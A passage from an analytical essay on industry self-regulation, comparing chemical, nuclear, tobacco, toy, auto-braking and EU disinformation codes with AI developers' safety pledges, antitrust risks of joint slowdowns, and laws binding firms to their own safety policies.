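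The problem is smaller when firms differ in size. If one firm in the example were large enough that the better reputation was worth $12 million to it, it would pay for the precaution whatever the others did. This may be why large, well-known companies often lead such efforts.

AI developers face a harder version of the problem, because a firm that takes precautions may also lose its lead. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its February 2026 rewrite, which turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. If other developers made the same promise, one company's improvement would oblige the rest to follow, and none would have to fear acting alone. But Williams and Freund worry that rivals will treat Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

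### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best test of whether a joint pledge changes conduct. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a joint pledge called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

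Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified areas for companies to work on but did not require particular results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report.

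*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether membership in the association reduced pollution. It used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that factories must report. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The study compared the association's members (130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996) with chemical firms that did not belong. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

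Because big plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit in the same year. They also weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as the theory predicts. So were firms that polluted more than others in their own line of business. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but the extra progress came from firms outside the program.

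The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. King and Lenox ran a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between firms, and so relied on those that joined or left during the period. In that test, the gap was not statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Neither point is evidence that Responsible Care reduced emissions.

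King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Membership could protect poor performers, because outsiders had trouble telling them apart from careful companies.

The industry replied, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security program that outsiders verified. From 2005 every member also had to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,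 likewise found no statistically significant effect on accidents. These results are a reason not to expect too much from the outside evaluators that AI companies have begun to admit, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without making the company safer.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents than on pollution. Membership appears to have cut accidents at members' plants by about 69% between 1988 and 2001, even allowing for differences between the firms that joined and those that did not. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas much of the harm from emissions falls on its neighbors. The program may have worked best where it taught firms to do something already in their own interest.

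### Why the nuclear operators did better

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Like the chemical makers, they feared that one company's accident would ruin the rest. But INPO sends its own teams to inspect and grade every plant. The chief executives hear each other's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

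INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers risked intervention by a regulator that could close its plant.

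Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence cannot separate INPO's contribution from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Self-regulation was also easier for the utilities because there were few of them and regulation kept them from competing hard. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public has to trust that the system works.

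AI developers are about as numerous as the nuclear utilities, but they compete fiercely with one another. They have no regulator equivalent to the NRC, and the Seoul commitments did not create a body to inspect them. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King looks back on his research and identifies outside pressure and impartial compliance checks as common features of effective programs. AI companies have started to arrange such checks, but a developer that fails one faces no penalty from its peers.

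### Pledges that are just strong enough to prevent a law

Some firms make a joint pledge because they expect something worse if they don't. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between an industry and the people its pollution harms. Those people can campaign for a law, but campaigning takes time and money. The firms move first by deciding how much to clean up voluntarily.

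Suppose a law would be worth $30 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $10 million. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and comes out $20 million ahead. If the firms voluntarily provide a cleanup worth slightly more than $20 million, the law would add less than $10 million, so a campaign is no longer worthwhile and the firms stop there. The public does slightly better than it would have by campaigning, and the firms avoid the stricter law, so under the model's assumptions both sides gain.

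The model predicts that firms will promise more when campaigning becomes easier. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this with data on toxic emissions from US states, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of how readily people could organize. Firms cut their emissions more in states where membership was higher. This supports the theory, but members may also be choosier customers or stricter neighbors, which could push firms to clean up without any threat of a law.

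AI policy fits the theory in part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while milder ones that matched what companies already did became law. Existing pledges may have made stricter bills seem unnecessary. The theory also predicts weaker pledges when the threat of law recedes, and Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory political climate among its reasons for loosening its policy in 2026.

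But the milder laws passed despite the pledges, and they adopted the pledges' central idea. Some developers did not oppose these laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and a company that already pays for a precaution has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

The theory also assumes that the public can see what firms are doing. If it cannot, an industry can hold off legislation by offering assurances instead of cleaning up.

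### The tobacco companies' assurances

In December 1953 researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer when painted on the skin of mice. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York that month and hired a public relations firm. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", to cooperate with public health officials, and to pay for research into smoking through a new joint committee.

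The committee funded scientists, but much of their work had little to do with whether smoking caused disease. For decades the companies insisted that the question was still open, although their own researchers had accepted much of the evidence.

The companies made another joint pledge in April 1964, three months after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC was proposing to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements. Under the industry's new Cigarette Advertising Code, companies agreed not to aim advertisements at people under 21, and not to make health claims without the approval of an administrator, who could impose fines of up to $100,000. On paper this was a much stronger sanction than anything in Responsible Care, but the administrator was chosen and paid by the companies and had no regulator's backing.

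In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred the FTC for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. The industry had also lobbied hard, so it is difficult to tell how much the code contributed, but its timing fits the theory of Maxwell and his colleagues.

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law written mainly against organized crime. To win, it had to show that the companies had taken part in a common enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case fraud by mail and broadcast. The companies denied any conspiracy and argued that the Constitution protected their statements as honest opinions in a scientific debate.

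In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies. She traced the enterprise to the Plaza Hotel meeting and treated the Frank Statement's promises as part of the scheme, because the companies had used them to keep people smoking while hiding what they knew about the dangers. She also found that the companies had marketed cigarettes to teenagers while denying it. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, holding that the Constitution does not protect fraud.

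The financial consequences were small. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled during the trial that this part of the law did not allow such an award. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrections, and appeals delayed the first ones until November 2017. She imposed no order on Liggett, a smaller company that had broken with the others in the 1990s and admitted that smoking causes disease.

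The tobacco case shows that companies that make a false promise together can each face more legal risk than if they had made it alone, because the coordination is itself evidence of a scheme. The tobacco companies denied a danger they knew about, whereas several AI companies publicize the dangers of their products. The two situations would be more alike if AI developers jointly assured the public that their testing was adequate when their own staff had told them it was not.

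### The antitrust limit on joint pledges

A sincere joint pledge can also be illegal. US antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who prove such an agreement can recover three times their losses. King and Lenox give antitrust rules as one reason that trade associations rarely punish members who ignore a code. A group of chemical companies that fined or excluded a rival might have to persuade a court that it acted to protect the public rather than its own members.

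On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all U.S. subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint focuses on September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace its progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. The companies did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment.

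The subscribers argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

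*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) strongly supports that argument. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck the rule down and held that a trade cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If the AI companies did agree to slow down, a safety justification alone might not make the agreement lawful.

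The subscribers first have to prove that there was an agreement. Rivals who independently reach the same opinion have not broken the law, and three executives publicly praising a rival's essay looks more like debate than agreement. The subscribers therefore cite the July staff statement about competitive pressure. Courts treat it as a sign of agreement when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. Slowing down is an obvious example, so the free-rider problem, which is the companies' best reason for wanting to act together, is also evidence that they did.

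The subscribers also have to show a loss. That is difficult, at least for Claude, because METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Subscribers have lost little from a promise to slow down that nobody has carried out.

The companies disagreed about how much legal protection they needed. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he did not think officials had to take part in them. Altman said that work on safety need not wait for a waiver. The two men may have had different conversations in mind. Companies take little legal risk when they tell each other about a newly discovered danger, but a great deal when they discuss when to release their next models.

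In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, stating that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without antitrust trouble, as long as they did not use the exchange to discuss prices or business plans.

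Guidance would not have stopped the September lawsuit, however, because it describes what the government will challenge and does not bind private plaintiffs. Only Congress could give the companies firm protection from subscribers' claims. But an exemption broad enough to cover an agreement on pace could also protect companies that wanted to delay a product for commercial reasons, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing those delays from ones made for safety.

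Developers who want to avoid antitrust problems can copy the Seoul commitments, which governments announced and which let each company set its own thresholds. That freedom weakens the commitments but also makes them hard to challenge as a restraint of trade. A law that applied the same limit to every developer would be safer still, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

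## How voluntary standards were written into regulation

A legislature that wants to bind a whole industry can save time by using a text the industry has already written. It can copy the text into law or incorporate it by reference, which makes the standard binding by naming it. For example, a regulation might require ladders to meet the 1968 edition of a particular standard, and an employer would have to obtain that standard to learn how to comply.

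US agencies often write voluntary standards into regulation, partly because a 1995 law requires them to use existing ones where practical. The private body that wrote the standard usually owns the copyright and may charge for copies, so people may have to pay to read the law. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org could post such standards online for free once the government had incorporated them into law.

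### Workplace safety

For much of the twentieth century, American employers took their safety standards from private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the National Fire Protection Association. Committees from the affected trades wrote the standards, which employers could usually ignore. By 1970 an estimated 14,000 workers a year were dying on the job. Congress responded with the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created a federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

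The act, as reproduced in the U.S. Code, gave the Secretary of Labor two years to adopt any "national consensus standard" without the public notice and comment that a new federal rule normally requires. According to Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace regulator, Congress allowed this because it wanted standards quickly, industries already knew these ones, and the people affected had already had a chance to comment on them. OSHA used the power in May 1971, a month after the act took effect, and adopted the private standards wholesale.

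The committees wrote "shall" for anything a firm had to do to meet the standard and "should" for anything they only recommended. The difference mattered little while the whole document was optional. In its 1971 notice, OSHA said it was adopting only the mandatory provisions and encouraged employers to follow the rest. But OSHA (1984) later acknowledged that it had copied some of the recommendations word for word, including one that certain agitators "should" preferably run on compressed air or another low-risk source of power. In other places it had changed "should" to "shall".

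Inspectors had little hope of enforcing provisions in which OSHA kept the word "should". The provisions that OSHA changed to "shall" looked enforceable, but the committees had never agreed to them as duties. Congress had allowed OSHA to skip public comment because people had already commented, but in these cases they had commented only on a recommendation. In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one of the altered provisions because OSHA had neither adopted the ANSI text as written nor followed the ordinary procedure for making a rule.

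In 1978 OSHA revoked 928 provisions that critics had ridiculed as nitpicking. In 1982 it proposed to revoke another 194 because they were only advisory, and its *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) removed 153 of them. The deleted advice kept some legal value because the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone, and a private standard can help to prove that an industry recognizes a hazard.

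Under OSHA's current regulation, *Incorporation by reference*, only the provisions of a named private standard that contain "shall" or similar language become law. OSHA must also publish a new notice before it can enforce a newer edition. This prevents a private committee from changing the law by itself, but it leaves old editions in force for a long time because OSHA is slow to make rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

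Disputes about the 1971 adoption have lasted even longer. In 2018 OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, was still working out which employers had to follow a 1971 rule on facilities for washing chemicals off the eyes and body.

The effect of the 1971 adoption on injuries is hard to isolate because workplace deaths had already been falling for decades. The best evidence concerns enforcement. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Binding rules therefore seem to reduce injuries when inspectors check compliance, though the study cannot show whether it matters that private committees wrote the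 original text.

### Toys

ASTM International, another private standards body, first published its toy standard, F963, in 1986. It covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and loud noises. The standard remained voluntary for 22 years, partly because the law generally bars the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), from imposing its own rule if a voluntary standard would adequately reduce the danger and most firms are likely to follow it. The tobacco companies had hoped their advertising code would prevent mandatory rules in a similar way.

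In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many because their paint contained too much lead. Lead paint on toys had been illegal in the United States since 1978, so the recalls exposed poor enforcement of an existing ban more than a gap in the voluntary toy standard, ASTM F963. But they gave Congress a reason to tighten toy safety rules more broadly. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 cut the permitted level of lead, required independent laboratory testing of children's products, and made F963 mandatory from February 2009.

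Congress adopted the toy standard F963 almost unchanged, declaring that it "shall be considered" a federal safety standard except for one section, one annex and anything that repeated existing law. Because Congress made the standard binding by statute, it did not appear in the Code of Federal Regulations until the CPSC added it in 2017.

Congress also provided a way to keep the mandatory standard up to date. When ASTM revises F963, it must notify the CPSC. The new edition becomes law 180 days later unless, within the first 90 days, the CPSC tells ASTM that the revision does not improve the safety of toys. According to the CPSC (2024), ASTM gave notice of the latest edition on October 23, 2023. The CPSC did not reject the revision, and it became binding on April 20, 2024.

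A new edition of the toy standard takes effect unless the CPSC acts to stop it, whereas OSHA has to act before a new edition can take effect. This keeps the toy standard current, but it also lets a private committee change the law if the regulator does nothing. Toymakers take part in ASTM's work, so they have some influence over rules that bind them. The CPSC's veto does limit the committee, because the agency has used it on parts of revisions. By its own account, it refused to adopt the 2017 edition's provision for testing toys that make sounds. Its *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2017) also shows that it kept the 2007 edition's toy chest requirements in force alongside the 2011 edition.

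The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year, 19 of them over lead, and 31 in 2013, none over lead. The new lead limit and laboratory tests probably caused most of the fall in lead recalls, but the number of recalls also depends on how hard officials look. The CPSC's estimates of toy injuries treated in emergency rooms did not fall over the same years.

The change hurt small toymakers most. A workshop that makes fifty wooden trains may have to pay for much the same laboratory tests as a company that makes a million. Congress gave small producers some relief in 2011, after makers of handmade toys complained.

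### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In January 2016 three consumer groups petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, to require it in all new light vehicles. Two months later NHTSA announced a voluntary pledge instead. It had negotiated the pledge together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

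Under terms published by the IIHS (2016), twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to fit automatic emergency braking to virtually all cars and trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by September 1, 2022, and to heavier ones of up to 10,000 pounds three years later. "Virtually all" meant 95% of the vehicles made in the production year beginning on the deadline. The carmakers agreed to report their numbers publicly every year, and *Consumer Reports* agreed to help monitor their progress.

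The required performance was modest. A system had to slow the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. A car approaching an obstacle at 25 miles per hour could therefore hit it at 15 and still pass. The Center for Auto Safety, one of the petitioners, called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" in *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016), objecting that carmakers could keep selling the system in costly option packages until 2022.

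Carmakers quickly fitted automatic braking to more vehicles. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, covers nine manufacturers with about 80% of the market. The table compares automatic braking with two features that the pledge did not cover.

| Model year | Automatic braking | Lane departure warning | Blind spot warning |
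|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0% | 12.6% | 25.1% |
| 2016 | 8.7% | 16.2% | 31.8% |
| 2017 | 25.3% | 32.6% | 38.2% |
| 2018 | 39.0% | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| 2019 | 56.3% | 62.1% | 55.2% |
| 2020 | 71.4% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| 2021 | 80.0% | 79.4% | 66.2% |
| 2022 | 85.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% |
| 2023 (to July) | 94.0% | 92.5% | 73.3% |

PARTS calls the pledge "instrumental" in this rise, but there are reasons for caution. Its members include the pledge's sponsor and several signatories. The other columns show that lane departure warning spread almost as fast without a pledge, and cars of the 2017 model year, when automatic braking made its first big jump, were largely designed before anyone signed. But lane warning often uses the same forward camera as automatic braking, so the pledge may have helped to spread both. Blind spot warning, which needs sensors elsewhere on the car, started well ahead and ended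 20 points behind.

The slowest companies provide better evidence that the pledge mattered. Toyota and Volvo were above 90% by 2019 and might have got there without the pledge. General Motors had reached only 29% by then, and Fiat Chrysler 10%, according to NHTSA. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, went from 43% to 96% in a single year. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that in the final year before the deadline, General Motors rose from 73% to 98%, Maserati from 71% to 96% and Porsche from 70% to 96%. The deadline is the obvious explanation for why companies that had trailed for years all sped up at the same time.

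The 95% target left room for exceptions, and carmakers could count heavy pickups together with everything else they built. General Motors therefore already met the later target across its whole output in 2023, with automatic braking on only 6% of its heavier vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2, 2026) announced that Stellantis was the last company to meet that target, with the system on all its heavier vehicles.

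Automatic braking prevents many crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records with police reports from 16 states for 7.7 million crashed vehicles. It compares crashes that the system is meant to prevent with crashes that it cannot affect. If cars without the system run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with the system do so only 51 times, the system has prevented about 49% of those crashes, however many miles each group drove.

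That is close to what PARTS found. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often, and 55.3% less often in crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. Newer systems reduced crashes by 53%, compared with 44% for older ones. Systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists, which the pledge did not require, reduced injury crashes with them by only 8.5%. The estimates include many systems far better than the pledge's minimum, and PARTS did not know whether drivers had switched them off.

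### The federal braking rule

While carmakers were still fulfilling the pledge, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation, in the infrastructure law of November 2021, to set a minimum performance standard for crash avoidance technology. NHTSA issued the standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Most manufacturers had until September 1, 2029, to comply.

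The requirement had changed from slowing a car to stopping it, and the industry objected. In November 2024, NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests for changes, but it clarified the rules on warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the rule. The group argued that avoiding every collision at up to 62 miles per hour was unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. The new administration asked for a pause in the case while it reviewed the rule, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

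On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In tests of 2025 models, systems had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The trucking magazine Land Line also quotes a concern in the proposal that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

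Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an unnecessary delay because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Most of those systems were never designed to meet the 2024 standard, so the figure does not undercut the regulator's case for an extension. But carmakers had more than five years to close the gap. The extension is only a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 deadline remains the law for now.

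### Whether the pledge hastened or delayed the rule

In 2016 NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could. Critics thought the agency was using the pledge to avoid regulating, and they sued when it missed a 120-day deadline for answering their petition (Center for Auto Safety, *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*). NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017 and gave the pledge as one of its reasons (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2017). It also argued that a fixed standard might hold back a fast-changing technology.

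In the same document, NHTSA estimated that a new safety rule often takes six to ten years to reach all new vehicles. On that timetable, a rule begun in 2016 would have covered every new car sometime between 2022 and 2026. The actual rule will apply in 2029 at the earliest, so the pledge may seem to have delayed the public's legal protection by three to seven years.

The slow progress of a braking rule for heavy trucks suggests that a rule for cars might also have taken years without the carmakers' pledge. Truck manufacturers were not part of that pledge, and NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to begin making a rule for trucks. It did not publish a proposal until June 2023, and by late 2026 it still had no final rule. The comparison isn't exact, because trucks are harder to brake safely than cars and truckers have complained of systems that stop for the shadow of an overpass. But a rule for cars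 begun in 2016 would also have faced an administration that, from January 2017, told agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one.

The pledge probably brought basic automatic braking to cars several years sooner, and delayed the stricter rule by less than its critics feared. It also put enough equipped cars on the road for researchers to measure how well the systems worked. But it gave the regulator a respectable reason to refuse a petition, and it left the public without a remedy if a company fell short. The share of Honda's cars with the system fell from 96% to 93% in 2022 because of supply problems, and the company faced no penalty. Until the rule applies, no federal law prevents a carmaker from removing the system from its cars.

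### Online disinformation in the European Union

In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to an EU Code of Practice on Disinformation, which covered political advertising and fake accounts, among other things. After two years the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that companies were applying it unevenly. The Commission started a revision in June 2021, and signatories adopted a stronger version a year later. According to the Commission, the 2022 text had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, including a promise to stop placing advertisements beside disinformation.

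By then the EU was completing the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create. Platforms that break the act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue. In January 2025 the code's signatories asked the Commission to recognize it under the act, and recognition took effect on July 1. The text hardly changed apart from technical amendments and small edits to its preamble, according to the website of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

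Since recognition, the Commission may treat full adherence to the code as a suitable way for a large platform to reduce its risks, and regulators will use the code as a benchmark when they judge whether a platform complies with the act. The independent auditors who examine these platforms every year must also check whether the platforms keep their commitments under the code. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that signing remains voluntary and that any signatory may withdraw.

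Twitter, since renamed X, left the code in 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. X was notably absent when the other large platforms agreed to the code's conversion, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. It was still bound by the Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included a misleading verification badge.

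Other companies stayed in the code but promised less. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that platforms cut the commitments they had signed up to by 31% in early 2025, just before the code gained legal weight. Some of the largest cuts were to commitments on fact-checking, the transparency of political advertising and help for researchers. Each company chooses which commitments to accept, so a company that expected an audit had a reason to drop the ones it was not keeping.

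The timing may have another explanation, since Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users, a decision with its own political background. Google told the Commission that month that adding fact-checks to its search results and videos was neither appropriate nor effective. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, objects that some platforms have abandoned commitments while still presenting themselves as signatories. Users therefore cannot tell what a company has promised just from knowing that it signed the code.

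No one has shown that the EU's disinformation code reduced disinformation. A 2023 pilot study in Poland, Slovakia and Spain found more of it on Twitter than on five other platforms, but a single comparison cannot show whether it fell over time. The European Commission has published the companies' first reports since the code was brought under the Digital Services Act. These describe what the companies did, which is easier to report than what users saw.

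### What the four cases have in common

| | Workplaces | Toys | Car braking | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary text | ANSI and fire-protection standards | ASTM F963 | 2016 pledge by 20 carmakers | 2018 EU code, strengthened in 2022 |
| Trigger for the law | High numbers of deaths at work | Lead-paint recalls of 2007 | An act of Congress in 2021, with most new cars already equipped | A general law on large platforms |
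| Legal technique | Mass adoption without public comment | Statute naming the standard, with automatic updates | New and stricter federal rule | Recognition of the code as a benchmark, with audits |
| Change in wording | Some "should" became "shall" | Almost none | From slowing the car to avoiding the collision | Almost none, but companies dropped commitments |
| Measured effect | Not separable from earlier trends; inspections cut injuries by 9.4% | Fewer recalls; injuries did not fall | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, before any rule applied | None shown |
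| What went wrong | Unenforceable advice and decades of disputes | Testing costs for small makers | Lawsuit and a proposed delay to 2031 | X left and others promised less |

In all four cases, a legislature had to act before the voluntary text became legally binding. NHTSA already had the power to require automatic braking in 2016 but chose a pledge instead. The CPSC had accepted a voluntary toy standard for two decades. Regulators are often content with a voluntary standard that works tolerably well, so people who want a binding one usually have to persuade legislators as well.

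Legislators also found it easier to act when most firms already did what the law would require, because such a law mainly affects the firms that lag behind. More than 80% of new cars from the makers that PARTS tracks had automatic braking when Congress ordered a rule. Firms resisted wherever the law went beyond ordinary practice, since a higher standard affects all of them. Employers fought the recommendations that OSHA had turned into duties, carmakers sued over the 62-mile-per-hour test, and platforms withdrew from fact-checking.

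The wording of a standard also affected how easily compliance could be checked. A laboratory can test whether a toy has a sharp edge, and a track test can measure whether a car slows by 10 miles per hour. An auditor deciding whether a platform has done enough against manipulation must rely much more on judgment. AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to the disinformation code because each company sets its own thresholds. The EU has since taken a similar approach with a code for general-purpose AI.

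Finally, someone has to keep a standard up to date after it becomes law. Congress gave that job to ASTM for toys, but the CPSC can veto ASTM's revisions. OSHA kept the job for itself and fell behind. Anyone writing a standard for a fast-changing technology into law has to choose between these arrangements. The toy arrangement works better for such a technology only if the regulator has enough expert staff to spot a bad revision within 90 days.

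### The codes that never became law

All four of these codes gained legal force, so they make codification look more likely than it is. Studying only these codes also makes it hard to tell which conditions cause codification. Suppose ten codes became law and all ten had testable wording. If 190 of the 200 codes that never became law also had testable wording, such wording would hardly help predict which codes become law. The toy standard had precise wording for 22 years before Congress made it binding.

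Codes that stayed voluntary are easy to find. Responsible Care has run for more than three decades, and no statute has adopted it. OSHA published voluntary guidelines on repetitive strain for meatpackers in 1990 and issued a binding rule for general industry in November 2000, but Congress repealed the rule four months later. A researcher who looked only in January 2001 would have counted the guidelines as a voluntary standard that became binding.

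Many other codes have probably been forgotten, because companies seldom announce that they have let one lapse, just as firms quietly stopped reporting on their climate targets for 2020. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of safety codes that includes the forgotten ones, so no one can say what share of all codes become law.

A voluntary standard can succeed without becoming regulation. In December 2003 carmakers agreed, again with the IIHS, to redesign sport utility vehicles and pickups by 2009 so that their front ends would line up better with the bumpers of ordinary cars. The agreement on front ends never became a federal standard, but the institute's researchers later found that newer sport utility vehicles had become much less likely to kill people in the cars they hit.

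## Laws that make AI developers follow their own safety policies

Regulators could set a test for automatic braking because engineers knew what a good system should do, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a frontier AI model is safe. A legislature can instead require each company to write, publish and follow its own safety policy, and can punish a company that violates it.

Under these laws, each company decides how strict its own duty is. If one developer promises that outsiders will test every major model, another promises only a yearly internal review, and neither brings in outside testers, only the first has broken the law. The state has an easier case than in a deception suit because it only has to show that the company didn't follow its published policy, not that customers read the policy or cared about it.

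### Two California forerunners

California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties it may share that information with. The act puts few limits on what sites collect, but a site breaks the law if it knowingly violates its own policy, or carelessly violates it in a significant way.

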